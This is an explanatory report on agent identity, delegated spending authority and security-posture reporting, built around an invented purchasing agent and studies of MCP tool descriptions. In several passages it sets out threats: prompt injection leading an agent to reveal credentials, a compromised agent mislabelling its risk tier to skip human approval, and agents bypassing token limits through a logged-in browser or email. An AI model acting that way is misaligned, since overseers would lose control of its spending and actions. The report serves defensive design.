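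If the screws cost €620, the agent needs further approval. The authorization server has to get that approval from Maria itself, for example through a notification on her phone, and then issue a new token. Many agent applications would instead show her a button to click, but Kasselman and colleagues do not accept a click in the agent's own interface as authorization. The existing standard for such notifications is not well suited to approvals in the middle of a task. Lombardo's *Assembly Required* describes a follow-up draft in which the service sends the agent a signed request for approval of one specific operation, and the agent passes it on.

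### Giving the agent its own name

The token lists the agent separately from Maria, but the agent still has to prove in step 4 that it is the purchasing agent.

Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software such as a web service or a scheduled job. Companies already use a system called SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) to name their workloads. The purchasing agent's SPIFFE identifier could be `spiffe://furniture.example/purchasing-agent`. Here `furniture.example` is the trust domain, within which the furniture maker assigns names. An IETF working group called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is standardising a broader kind of identifier that includes SPIFFE's. Under Kasselman and colleagues' draft, every agent has exactly one WIMSE identifier.

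Anyone can type that name into a request, so the agent also needs a credential that links the name to a cryptographic key. WIMSE's credential is either a certificate or a signed token. The agent signs a short proof for each request with its private key, and the marketplace checks the proof against the public key in the credential. Someone who copies the credential can't use it without the private key.

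Kasselman and colleagues recommend credentials that expire quickly and renew automatically, each time after a check of the agent's software and the environment it runs in. They advise against permanent API keys, partly because these are hard to replace. They also forbid giving the model access to any credentials, since a prompt injection could make it reveal them, so the code around the model has to store the credentials and attach them to requests.

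A SPIFFE identifier doesn't contain permissions or identify the user. If Maria and a colleague each give the purchasing agent a task, the identifier is the same for both, and only the `sub` field shows whose task it is.

Kasselman and colleagues argued at a June 2026 meeting that the industry has to settle identity before it can deal with authorization, according to the IETF's *WIMSE Interim June 03 2026* (2026). Not everyone agrees that an agent is a workload. The IETF's July minutes record one participant's objection that the draft mixed up its definitions, and another's question about whether an agent with only a client name and a secret would count as a workload. The working group adopted the draft anyway, and by 9 September it had replaced Kasselman and colleagues' text with its own version, which is still a draft.

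Some large platforms already accept this kind of identity. Lombardo, who co-wrote the draft, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake let workloads log in with short-lived credentials instead of API keys. He takes this as support for the draft's approach, although these logins work for ordinary programs as well as agents.

### Signing requests to a website

An agent often visits websites where neither it nor its user has an account. Web Bot Auth, which another IETF working group is developing, lets the agent identify itself to such a site by signing its requests.

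The furniture maker publishes the agent's public key in a directory at a fixed address on its domain. The agent signs parts of each request, including the address of the site it is visiting and an expiry time, and adds a header that points to the directory. The site fetches the key and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later visits.

A valid signature shows the site that the sender holds a key published by `furniture.example`, so the site knows where to look for an Agent Card. The signature doesn't show who the agent is working for or how much it may spend. To learn this, a site needs something else, such as x401, a protocol from the identity company Proof. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that x401 lets any online service request proof of who authorised an agent's actions.

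The signature protects only the parts of a request that the agent signs. Kasselman and colleagues point out that the component called the request target normally covers the path and query, but not the site's address. If an agent signed only that component, an attacker could copy a request for one site and send it to another, where the signature would still be valid.

WIMSE has its own method for signing web requests, based on the same underlying standard. When a participant at the July meeting asked whether it was aligned with Web Bot Auth, its presenter, Yaron Sheffer, said no. The purchasing agent may therefore have to sign its requests one way for business partners and another way for public websites.

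### Working out what the agent may spend

Suppose the furniture maker replaces its single €5,000 limit with separate limits for the buyer, the agent and the task:

| Limit | Who sets it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's spending limit | The finance department | €5,000 |
| The agent's registration with the marketplace | The furniture maker's IT department | €1,000 |
| The token for restocking screws | Maria, through the authorization server | €500 |

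An order has to satisfy all three limits, so the agent's effective permission is to spend up to €500. The effective permission is the lowest figure for amounts of money, and the entries in common for lists. If the registration allows suppliers A and B and the token allows B and C, the agent may buy only from B.

If the purchasing agent gives part of the task to a sub-agent, it can let the sub-agent spend at most €500. The registration allows €1,000, but the purchasing agent has only €500 to pass on. If €500 is the budget for the whole task, the marketplace also has to keep a running total. Otherwise the agent could give two sub-agents €500 each, and together they could spend €1,000 without either exceeding its own limit.

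An Agent Card that describes the agent as "authorised to spend up to €1,000" would be accurate about its registration but misleading for this task. A platform that relied on the card could accept a €900 order that Maria hadn't authorised. Updating the card more often wouldn't solve this, because the agent may be working on several tasks with different limits at once. The card could instead give €1,000 as the registered maximum and refer platforms to the token for the current task.

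The token can also be out of date. If the finance department cuts Maria's limit to €300 that afternoon, the token will still give it as €500. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that services subscribe to notifications of such changes and stop relying on earlier decisions when they receive one. Short-lived tokens also help, since the agent soon has to request a new one.

*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) explains why a platform has to check both the agent's authority and the user's. Suppose the purchasing agent is allowed to cancel orders, and a dishonest supplier tricks it into asking to cancel another customer's order. If the marketplace checks only that the agent is allowed to cancel orders, it will let the request through. This is known as the confused deputy problem. But if the agent inherits all of Maria's permissions, an attacker who takes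 control of it can spend €5,000.

### Passing authority between companies

Within one company, existing standards handle much of this. When the marketplace receives the €300 order, its order service may need to call separate stock and payment services. Forwarding the agent's access token to them would be risky, because a thief who found it in a log could place a different order. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token for a transaction token, which covers only this order at this amount and can't be used as an access token.

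Now suppose the purchasing agent asks a sourcing company's agent to find hinges. That agent hands the job to a sub-agent, which places an order on the marketplace. The marketplace has never dealt with the sourcing company and has to check whether the order is within the authority Maria gave. Reece argues that no widely used mechanism lets it do this without contacting the companies involved.

OAuth's token exchange method can show that one program is acting for another, but the marketplace generally can't tell from the resulting token whether any agent passed on more authority than it had received. It usually has to trust the issuer to have prevented this. It also can't rule out that an agent along the way replaced Maria's name with someone else's. Some systems don't distinguish between the agents at all. At the July WIMSE meeting, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use their orchestrator's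 credentials, so every request appears to come from the orchestrator.

Kasselman and colleagues do offer a way for an agent to cross company boundaries. The agent exchanges its token for a signed grant, then exchanges the grant for a new token at the other company's authorization server. This works if that server trusts whoever signed the grant. Reece is concerned with companies that have made no such arrangement.

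The marketplace could contact the furniture maker about every order, but Reece would rather avoid this because it slows orders down, stops them if the furniture maker's server is offline, and shows the furniture maker when and where its agent uses its authority. The marketplace can instead check stored keys and a stored list of cancelled permissions. If Maria cancels the task at 10:00 and the marketplace last updated its list at 9:00, it may still accept an order at 10:05. Reece proposes a maximum age for the list, after which the marketplace must refuse orders until it has a newer one.

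The marketplace also needs to know who it is dealing with. It can fetch the sourcing company's public key automatically, but that doesn't prove the key belongs to the real company of that name. Someone has to establish the link between key and company the first time the two companies deal with each other. Reece thinks they can then maintain that link when either company changes its keys.

The furniture maker might also require a person to approve every payment above €400. Reece wants that condition to stay attached to the authority however many agents pass it on, and wants each approval to apply to one exact order and work only once. Two developers tested their own systems against this requirement. One reported meeting part of it and the other most of it, but neither system could carry the condition along the chain of agents. Reece suspects that current token formats cannot express it.

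Even a solution that met all ten of Reece's requirements would depend on the agent having no other way to act. A valid chain of tokens can't prove this, because it proves only which authority the agent presented. If the purchasing agent can also use Maria's logged-in browser, it can place orders there and ignore the €500 token.

Reece's paper is an individual submission that no working group has adopted. He says his implementation covers all ten requirements, but he has not yet published the details. In July, he told the IETF (2026) about a patent or patent application relating to the requirements, which could matter to companies that want to build on them. *A Layered Requirements Mapping for Cross-Organization Agent Delegation* (Rampalli, 2026) compares two proposed solutions with an earlier list of nine requirements.

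### Reporting before each action

An agent with an ordinary access token can usually act any number of times until the token expires. Some governance systems require agents to report to them before every consequential action. One example is the Agent Governance Protocol (AGP) from the Banking Industry Architecture Network (BIAN), which develops standards for banking software. Cisco's Agent Gateway Protocol, which routes messages between agents, has the same initials but is unrelated.

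BIAN's *Introduction* describes six steps. For the €300 order of screws, they would work roughly like this:

1. The agent registers the task. It gives the outcome it wants, the person it is acting for and a risk tier.
2. The furniture maker's name goes on the task as its sponsor, together with the name of an accountable owner.
3. An authorised controller issues a capability token for the specific actions the agent may take, with a spending limit if needed.
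4. The agent records the action it has chosen, its reasons and a score for how uncertain it is.
5. A policy engine compares the action with the company's rules. It can allow the action, require human approval, deny it or hold the task for review.
6. The agent submits the action. A final check confirms that the earlier steps are complete, and the system then writes a signed receipt and an entry in a permanent record.

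Low-risk and medium-risk actions go through in one exchange, while high-risk actions wait for a person to approve them. If the server accepted whatever tier the agent gave, a compromised agent could label a €20,000 order as low-risk and skip that approval. The server could prevent this by working out the tier itself from the amount and the supplier.

If the model writes the reasons and the uncertainty score, they deserve as little weight as its other answers about itself. They could still help an investigator, who could compare the stated reason for an order with the order itself. The capability token is stronger evidence because it comes from the controller, which can also revoke it.

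BIAN's *What is AGP?* claims that nobody can alter or remove an entry in the record. A hash links each entry to the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Someone who controlled the whole record could still change an entry and recalculate all the hashes without being detected, unless another party had kept a copy of a recent one.

BIAN says it is "structurally impossible" for an agent to act without authority and policy clearance. That can be true only if every route to the marketplace goes through AGP. If the agent can also place an order by emailing a supplier from an ordinary account, it can skip all six steps, just as it could bypass its token by using Maria's browser.

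BIAN says developers can add AGP to an agent in about ten lines of code and use it with MCP, A2A and two protocols for payments and commerce. Neither introduction to AGP names a company that uses it or gives results from its use.

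## What would a report on an agent's security posture contain?

A token can show the marketplace that Maria approved a €500 order, but not that the agent's software has an unpatched flaw or that an attacker has copied its key. A posture report would cover such problems, but it has no agreed format. Vendors even define agent posture differently, according to NHIMG's *AI Agent Posture Management*. Several people have sent proposals to the IETF as individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which carry no endorsement. One of the newest, *Security Requirements for AI Agents* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), was still an individual draft when it was updated on 21 October 2026.

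### A signed posture assertion

One of the more detailed proposals is a pair of drafts from April 2026 by Jake Miller, both due to expire on 29 October unless he renewed them. In the first, *Zero-Trust Negotiation Protocol (ZTNP)* (2026), he argues that checking identity is not enough, because a service can present a valid certificate while it has critical vulnerabilities or is under attack. His protocol adds a check at the start of each session:

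1. The marketplace sends the purchasing agent a random number.
2. The agent returns a "posture assertion" that includes the number, so an attacker can't reuse an old one. An issuer that has assessed the agent signs the assertion.
3. The marketplace compares the assertion with its own rules and either refuses the session or issues a short-lived permit for it.

The assertion names the issuer, the agent and the security framework the issuer used, and gives a tier and an expiry time. It also has true-or-false flags, of which ZTNP defines five: `critical_open`, `incident_open`, `pii_access_allowed`, `secrets_access_allowed` and `code_exec_allowed`. Only the first two describe the agent's security condition, by reporting an unresolved critical issue or an ongoing incident. The other three are permissions to read personal data, use secrets and run code. Issuers apply their own severity scales, so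 one may set `critical_open` for a flaw that another would rate as minor.

The tier is a whole number defined by the framework, and Miller forbids comparing tiers across frameworks. His example gives an agent tier 3 under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. That framework has no numbered tiers, so someone would first have to publish a scale for it. If the issuer checked only that the agent holds its own key, the tier can't be higher than 1.

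The second draft, *Zero-Trust Intent Protocol (ZTIP)* (Miller, 2026), covers safeguards. It defines fields for whether the agent logs every tool call in a tamper-evident record, whether something checks its output before anyone acts on it, and whether it has controls against data leaks. Another field gives the policy on human approval: never, for high-risk actions, when data leaves the company, or always.

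Another field, `prompt_injection_tested`, records whether anyone has tested the agent against hidden instructions. Miller concedes that a bare `true` is only the vendor's word, because it doesn't identify the test. He therefore lets the issuer attach evidence: who ran the test, the method, the date, how long the result should count, and a hash of the test report. But the evidence has no field for the result. An agent could obey every hidden instruction in the test and still be truthfully marked `true`, so the marketplace would have to get the report to find out how the agent did.

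### Planned and actual configuration

Two other individual drafts each propose a file that a company could use to set up an agent. *Agent Definition Language (ADL)* (Nederveld, 2026) puts identity, capabilities, tools, permissions, security requirements and runtime settings into one JSON document. The format in *AAIF* (2026) includes memory settings, runtime policy, telemetry and human approval. Developers can check a file in this format offline and keep it under version control.

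ADL comes close to covering capability, permission and posture together. But a posture report has to describe how an agent is running now, which may differ from what its definition file specifies. If the furniture maker's file requires a sandbox and an engineer switches the sandbox off to fix a bug, the file still lists the sandbox as required.

The same gap appears in a working product, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which has code for agent identities, policy rules, sandboxing, signed audit logs and detecting unusual behaviour. Microsoft's *NIST RFI* (2026) compares the toolkit with questions NIST asked about agent security. On 11 March 2026, a program searched the toolkit's files for words such as "sandbox" and "audit" and produced 25 ratings: 8 "yes", 15 "partial" and 2 "gap". Microsoft calls the result a self-assessment and notes that the scan did not check how the software behaves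 when it runs. The furniture maker could install the toolkit, leave the sandbox off and still cite a "yes" for sandboxing.

The toolkit was rated "partial" on assessing a particular agent, because it has tests and logs but no standard way to score them. It was also rated "partial" on information from upstream developers, such as the company that supplies the model. The toolkit can refer to an inventory of AI components, but it doesn't require suppliers to provide one.

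### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is such an inventory. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines it as a nested list of the elements that make up an application or system. If researchers find a flaw in a library for reading PDFs, a company can search its SBOMs for every program that contains the library.

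An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) focuses on code. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries, led by Italy and Germany, published minimum elements for an SBOM for AI (G7, 2026). CyberMaterial's list of what AI adds to the inventory includes the model's origins, training data, fine-tuning history, prompts and outside services. The G7 guidance is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following it could help companies meet some duties under the EU AI Act. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says it expects the minimum elements to change as the technology does.

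An agent's components can change between software releases, for example when someone connects the agent to a new MCP server. The security foundation OWASP therefore proposes an Agent Bill of Materials (AgBOM), which *Inspect with AgBOM* describes as a dynamic inventory of an agent's tools, models, capabilities and dependencies. It extends three existing software bill of materials (SBOM) formats, so companies wouldn't have to adopt a new one. The specification is unfinished, and OWASP's *AgBOM with CycloneDX*, which has an example in one of those formats, is marked as work in progress.

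Some software already produces these inventories. Joch's *AgBOM* lists the tools, models, memory and data sources that an agent depends on, along with each component's author, version and configuration. Another tool, agent-bom, traces links from an agent to its MCP servers, their tools, the software packages behind them and the credentials within reach. Operators run it on their own machines and can repeat the scan to see what has changed.

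An inventory of the agent's components would help the furniture maker find a vulnerable PDF reader, but it wouldn't show whether anyone has tested the agent or how long its logs are kept. The table compares the items a fuller report would need with the fields in Miller's drafts and the other proposals.

| Item | Miller's two drafts | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A company name within the agent's identifier | Author of each component, in Joch |
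| Model and version | Optional list of components | AgBOM |
| System-prompt version | No field | Prompts, in CyberMaterial's list for AI SBOMs |
| Connected tools | Optional list of components | AgBOM and ADL |
| Credentials and their age | Permission to use secrets, but no age | Credentials within reach, in agent-bom |
| Sandboxing | Permission to run code, but no sandbox field | Runtime settings, in ADL |
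| Safeguards | Human approval, output checks and leak controls | Human approval, in AAIF |
| Logging | Whether a tamper-evident record covers all tool calls | Telemetry settings, in AAIF |
| Last test | Date, tester and method, but no result | – |

### A posture report for the purchasing agent

With no standard to follow, the furniture maker and the marketplace would have to agree on their own format. A short report might look like this:

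```
{
  "agent": "spiffe://furniture.example/purchasing-agent",
  "owner": "Head of purchasing, Example Furniture Ltd",
  "reported_at": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
  "agent_version": "1.4.0",
  "model": "example-model-2026-09",
  "system_prompt_version": 12,
  "tools": [
    { "name": "read_catalogue", "provider": "marketplace.example" },
    { "name": "place_order", "provider": "marketplace.example" },
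    { "name": "send_email", "version": "3.2.0" },
    { "name": "read_pdf", "version": "2.0.1" }
  ],
  "credentials": [
    { "for": "marketplace.example", "created": "2026-07-12" },
    { "for": "mail.furniture.example", "created": "2026-11-24" }
  ],
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "allowed_hosts": ["marketplace.example", "mail.furniture.example"]
  },
  "safeguards": { "human_approval_above_eur": 400 },
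  "logging": { "all_tool_calls": true, "kept_days": 90 },
  "last_test": {
    "kind": "prompt injection",
    "date": "2026-10-20",
    "agent_version": "1.3.0",
    "attempts": 200,
    "successful_attacks": 6
  },
  "incident_open": false
}
```

The report gives the age of each key but not the key itself. The marketplace key is 142 days old, so the marketplace might ask the furniture maker to replace it.

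In the test, hidden instructions worked in 6 of 200 attempts, or 3%, but the testers used version 1.3.0 and the agent now runs 1.4.0. If the furniture maker added the PDF reader between those versions, nobody has tested whether a malicious quotation can take over the agent. A platform couldn't learn the success rate or the change of version from a field that contained only the word "tested".

The last line means that the furniture maker knows of no open incident. If the engineer who copied the access key into a log file hasn't told anyone, the value will be `false` and the report will show no problem.

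Software on the furniture maker's side should fill in most of this from the agent's actual settings, and the model shouldn't write any of it. The software can read the tool versions and the dates of the keys directly, but a person has to enter the owner and the test.

### What the marketplace can observe

The marketplace can learn some things without the report. It issued one of the two keys, so it knows that key's age. It also records which of its tools the agent calls, how often, and from which network addresses. If those calls start coming from an unfamiliar address, the marketplace may notice a stolen key before the furniture maker does. When Maria approves an order through its authorization server, the marketplace records that too.

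The platform can't see the agent's other tools, the email key, the system prompt, the sandbox or the logs, because they are all on the furniture maker's side. It also can't tell whether a clerk approved the order in the furniture maker's own software, because the order looks the same either way. A company that hosts other people's agents on its own servers could check many more of these items directly.

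Even the furniture maker depends on someone else for a few items. If it rents the model from a provider that changes the model without changing its name, the furniture maker will report the old version in good faith.

### The precedent of Network Endpoint Assessment

Companies had a similar problem with laptops. An employee might take one home for a month, miss several security updates and then reconnect it to the office network. Microsoft, Cisco and an industry group, the Trusted Computing Group, each had a system for checking computers as they joined, but the systems didn't work together well. *Network Endpoint Assessment (NEA)* (Sangster, Khosravi and colleagues, 2008) set out what a common system would need. It already used the word "posture" for a computer's security condition.

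If Maria's laptop joined the furniture maker's office network under NEA, the check would go like this:

1. A server on the network asks for certain facts, such as the version of the operating system and whether the firewall is on.
2. Small programs on the laptop, called posture collectors, look up the answers. One might handle the operating system and another the antivirus software.
3. On the server, a posture validator for each subject compares the answers with the company's policy.
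4. The server combines the validators' results into one decision and sends it to the laptop, with instructions for fixing any problem.

The network can then admit the laptop, give it limited access or keep it out. A laptop that passes can also receive a signed, dated result to show next time instead of going through a full check, much like the assertion in Miller's draft.

NEA also made more progress on shared fields than the agent proposals have. *PA-TNC* (Sangster and Narayan, 2010) defined standard fields for facts such as the installed packages and whether a factory default password still works, so collectors and validators from different vendors could use them without a private agreement. Agents don't yet have standard fields for facts such as the system-prompt version or the age of a key.

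Sangster and colleagues mostly had in mind a company that owned both the network and the laptop. They also allowed for a contractor who agreed to follow a client's policy in return for access. They did not expect a coffee shop to inspect its customers' laptops, partly because that could invade their privacy. The furniture maker is in the contractor's position if its agreement with the marketplace requires posture reports. An unknown agent that visits a public website is more like the coffee shop's customer, and the site has little basis to demand the same information.

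### The lying endpoint

NEA works only if the laptop's report is accurate. Malicious software on a laptop could give the collectors false answers, and the server would then admit an infected machine because it had passed every check. Sangster and colleagues acknowledged this problem and left "lying endpoints" out of the project's scope.

An infected machine could also pass off a healthy machine's answers as its own. It would log in with its own valid credentials, forward the server's questions to the healthy machine and send back the replies. Sangster and colleagues wanted later protocols to prevent this by tying each report cryptographically to the machine that had logged in.

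A later IETF draft on checking computers wasn't meant to solve the lying endpoint problem either. Haynes describes its main purpose as keeping healthy machines healthy by showing administrators which ones need updates. Posture reports from agents would be useful for the same reason. An honest furniture maker might learn from its own report that a key is five months old, or that nobody has tested the latest version.

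The reports are much weaker evidence about a dishonest operator or a compromised agent. A furniture maker that would lose access by reporting an open incident has a reason not to report it. An attacker who controls the computer running the collectors can choose what the collectors report. Attestation, in which hardware signs evidence of what software is running, is one attempt to solve this.

### Drift and the age of a report

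An accurate report becomes outdated when the agent changes, which security teams call drift. NHIMG gives the example of a customer-support agent approved to access tickets and customer records, which someone later connects to the billing system without approval. A check at launch would have missed this, and NHIMG says the most common mistake is treating posture as a one-time check.

An agent can also fall out of compliance without changing. If a supplier releases an urgent fix for its PDF reader and the marketplace starts to require that fix, the purchasing agent fails the new rule until the furniture maker installs it. Sangster and colleagues wanted NEA to repeat its checks for both reasons.

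The simplest approach is to report at fixed intervals. Suppose changes to an agent arrive at random at an average rate r, and the furniture maker sends a report every T. At a time t after a report, the chance that at least one change has made it outdated is 1 − e^(−rt). Averaging this from t = 0 to t = T gives the share of time for which the marketplace's latest report is wrong:

1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

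With one change a day and one report a day, rT is 1 and the share is about 37%. Other combinations give these results:

| Rate of change | Hourly reports | Daily reports | Weekly reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 2% | 37% | 86% |
| One a week | 0.3% | 7% | 37% |

Miller's draft recommends accepting an assertion fetched in advance for no more than an hour, but the marketplace policy in its example accepts assertions up to a day old. If an agent changes once a day, the one-day limit could leave the marketplace with outdated information more than a third of the time.

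The formula counts every change equally, so a corrected typo in the system prompt matters as much as a new payment tool. It also assumes that changes are independent. In practice, a developer may make ten changes in an afternoon and none for the rest of the month. Reports would then be outdated less often than the formula predicts, but the outdated periods would probably come just after a large update, when new faults are most likely.

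The furniture maker could instead send a notice whenever something changes. NEA's model allows this, since collectors monitor the laptop for changes and can trigger a new assessment. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework provides a standard way to send such notices between companies. The receiver subscribes to certain kinds of event, and the sender delivers a signed message when one occurs. The framework's established events cover user accounts, sessions and devices, so the marketplace and the furniture maker would need to agree on others, such as the addition of a tool.

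If an agent changed once a day and each notice arrived within a minute, its report would be outdated less than 0.1% of the time. Notices would also reduce traffic, because a marketplace with 10,000 such agents would receive about 10,000 notices a day instead of 240,000 hourly reports.

The disadvantage is that a lack of notices is ambiguous. If the marketplace receives none for a week, the agent may not have changed, the software that sends the notices may have crashed, or an attacker may have switched it off. Adding a daily report would reveal a crash within a day, although an attacker could keep sending reports that showed nothing wrong. Neither method would reveal the key in the log file unless the furniture maker had software that searched its logs for keys.

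## How often are such declarations missing or wrong?

Few real agents come with anything like the furniture maker's posture report, which is an invented example. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents available at the end of 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Perplexity's Comet browser. They used public documents and emails with developers, and did not test the agents.

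### Safety documents for 30 agents

Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the index's 1,350 entries (17%). Of the 240 safety entries, 135 (56%) were empty.

| What the developer offered or had published | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| A bug bounty or a programme for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Details of a sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
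| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Evidence of third-party testing | 3 |

For 23 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no information about third-party testing. The four agents with system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, although one of the paper's case studies counts only two. Most of the other published evaluations cover only the underlying model, not the whole agent. According to the project's website, AI Agent Index (2025), 13 of the 30 agents work with very little human involvement, and only 4 of those 13 have any published safety evaluation of the agent.

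Safety information was scarcest for business platforms on which customers build their own agents, where 66% of the entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat agents. The furniture maker might well have built its purchasing agent on such a platform. The vendor can't predict which tools each customer will connect, and the customer can't inspect the model, so neither can describe the finished agent without the other. One of these vendors, HubSpot, names a company that tested its product for ways to break in but gives neither the method nor the results, so a platform learns about as much as it would from Miller's `prompt_injection_tested` field.

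A developer may have tested an agent whose entry is empty but kept the results private or shown them only to paying customers. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded in any form, and the researchers received substantive comments on just 4 of the 30 agents. An unpublished test is still little better than no test for the marketplace, which has no contract with most of these developers.

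Many agents don't identify themselves. The developers of 7 agents publish a stable name and a range of network addresses that websites can use to recognise the agent's requests. Another 6 send requests that look like they come from a person using Chrome. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

### Tools without annotations

Of the 30 agents, 20 can connect to MCP servers, so what they do also depends on tools that other people write and describe. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, measured how many of those tools have annotations. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from 7,258 active servers in the official MCP registry. All of them run on the user's computer and come from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Afsar started each server once, without login credentials, and asked for its list of tools. Earlier studies had mostly used popular servers,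 or had repaired servers until they ran.

Of the 400 servers, 195 started properly, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials and 2 were no longer available. A platform that counted registry entries would therefore greatly overestimate how many tools an agent could use.

The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools. None of the tools had a serious error in its input schema, and all but 7 had a description, but 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations. Of the servers, 72 annotated every tool, 122 annotated none, and one offered no tools. This suggests that missing annotations depend more on whether a developer uses annotations at all than on the particular tool. Afsar allows that some servers may annotate only some of their tools. Although none of the 194 servers with tools did this, the true share could be as high as 1.5%, and an earlier, unpublished run had found four.

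Afsar had previously run the same software on 24 hand-picked servers, many of them well known, and found that 41.5% of their tools lacked annotations. A platform that looked only at popular servers would underestimate how often annotations are missing on the rest.

The random draw covered only servers of this kind, which make up about 30% of the registry, and that share is falling as more developers host their servers online. Afsar also checked only whether annotations were present, so some of the 41.2% of tools that have them may have false ones.

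### Descriptions that do not match the code

A client can treat an unlabelled tool cautiously, but it has no such warning when a description is wrong. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University in China compared tools' descriptions with what the tools' code does. They count a tool's name and input schema as part of its description, because the model sees all of these but not the code.

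They separate a tool's functionality, written Φ, from its effects on its surroundings, written Ψ, such as changing a file or sending data. Each has a claimed version, from the description, and an actual version, from the code. A tool T has a description-code inconsistency (DCI) under this condition:

DCI(T) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

The symbol ∨ means "or", and ⊈ means "is not contained in". A tool is inconsistent if it does a different job from the one described, or if it has any effect that the description leaves out. A tool still counts as consistent if its description lists an effect that the code never has.

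Shi and colleagues distinguish seven types of mismatch. The first four concern functionality and the last three concern effects. A tool for reading suppliers' quotations could have any of them:

| Type | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | "Reads a PDF quotation." | Also searches the company's cloud storage for other quotations |
| Overclaimed functionality | "Reads PDF and Word quotations." | Reads only PDFs |
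| Misclaimed functionality | "Reads a PDF quotation." | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous functionality | "Processes quotations." | Reads PDFs |
| Resource overconsumption | "Reads a PDF quotation." | Indexes the whole disk first |
| State mutation | "Reads a PDF quotation." | Also lets every user edit the folder |
| Data leakage | "Reads a PDF quotation." | Also sends the text to an outside server |

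Reading thousands of tools by hand would take too long, so the researchers built a program called DCIChecker. It works in three steps:

1. It finds a tool's description in the server's source code. It then collects the function behind the tool, the other functions which that one calls, up to three levels down, and any sensitive operations such as sending data.
2. It gives the description and the code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two opposite questions. One asks whether they are consistent and the other whether they are inconsistent. Each time, the model also names the type of any mismatch.
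3. If the two answers differ, the model gets both sets of reasons and makes a final decision.

To validate the program, the researchers checked by hand 200 tools that it had flagged and 200 that it had passed. It was right about 387 of them, or 96.75%. The model did worse when it was asked only one of the program's two questions. When asked only whether a description was consistent, it found 47% of the real mismatches. When asked only the opposite question, it found all of them, but about a fifth of its reports were false alarms. A platform that only asks a model "Is this description accurate?" could therefore miss about half the mismatches.

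Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. It flagged 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. But 2,170 tools had no description to compare, and the rate among the other 17,030 was 11.2%.

The hand check suggests the true rate is somewhat higher. Of the 200 checked tools that DCIChecker had passed, 5 were inconsistent, and of the 200 checked tools it had flagged, 8 were consistent. If those error rates hold across all 17,030 tools, DCIChecker missed about 380 inconsistent tools and wrongly flagged about 75 consistent ones. Correcting for both gives roughly 2,200 inconsistent tools, or 13%. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the five missed cases.

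Blank descriptions were also far more common here than in Afsar's sample, where only 7 of 2,766 tools had no description. The programming language may explain part of the difference. If a developer doesn't write a description, MCP's Python library uses the comment at the top of the function, so the description is blank only if both are missing.

### Why descriptions go wrong

Mismatched functionality made up 75.2% of the cases that DCIChecker found, and undeclared effects the other 24.8%. The most common single type was overclaiming, at 35.4%. Often this only wastes time, because the agent picks a tool that can't do the job. It is more serious when the missing feature is a safeguard. One tool for submitting orders to a trading exchange was described as requiring the user's approval for each order, but its code submitted orders immediately. If `place_order` had the same fault, the furniture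 maker would wrongly believe that a clerk was checking orders.

Some of the undeclared effects would also worry the furniture maker. One tool was described as converting PDFs on the user's computer, but it uploaded them to an outside service. Another was described as only repeating a message, but it also returned a secret key.

A developer can cause any of these mismatches without meaning to deceive. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers may change the code without updating the description, describe features they have planned but not built, or leave out side effects they consider unimportant. Their example is a weather tool that saves each city a user asks about to make recommendations later. The developer may see this as a helpful extra, but the user never learns of it.

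The clustering of errors is also consistent with carelessness. The 183 servers with three or more inconsistent tools, about 8% of the total, accounted for 60% of all cases. Servers with several inconsistent tools tended to repeat the same type of mismatch, perhaps because their developers had copied one template from tool to tool. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 servers in the registry for 89 days and found that only 8.6% had their descriptions rewritten. Some of the others may not have needed a rewrite, if their code hadn't changed.

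Some developers may still have been dishonest. Shi and colleagues did not investigate motives, so their 9.93% error rate can't be read as a rate of fraud. They also read the code without running it and covered only Python servers.

Developers have a reason to make their descriptions attractive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, had models choose among servers that did the same job. A server whose description met the researchers' quality standard was chosen 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Accuracy is part of that standard, but a model that can't see the code can't tell an accurate description from a false one that is equally well written.

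Wang and colleagues also examined descriptions from 10,831 servers. On 3,449 servers (32%), a description gave the wrong meaning for one of a tool's inputs, and on 3,093, a description did not explain what the tool returns. An agent that reads an input called `quantity` as a number of boxes, when the tool expects single items, could order the wrong amount even if the tool itself works correctly.

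### Approval before a destructive call

A correct label protects users only if the client acts on it. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined servers and clients to find out whether a person gets to approve a destructive action. They took 1,000 server code repositories from the official MCP registry, including the 200 most popular and 800 drawn at random. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

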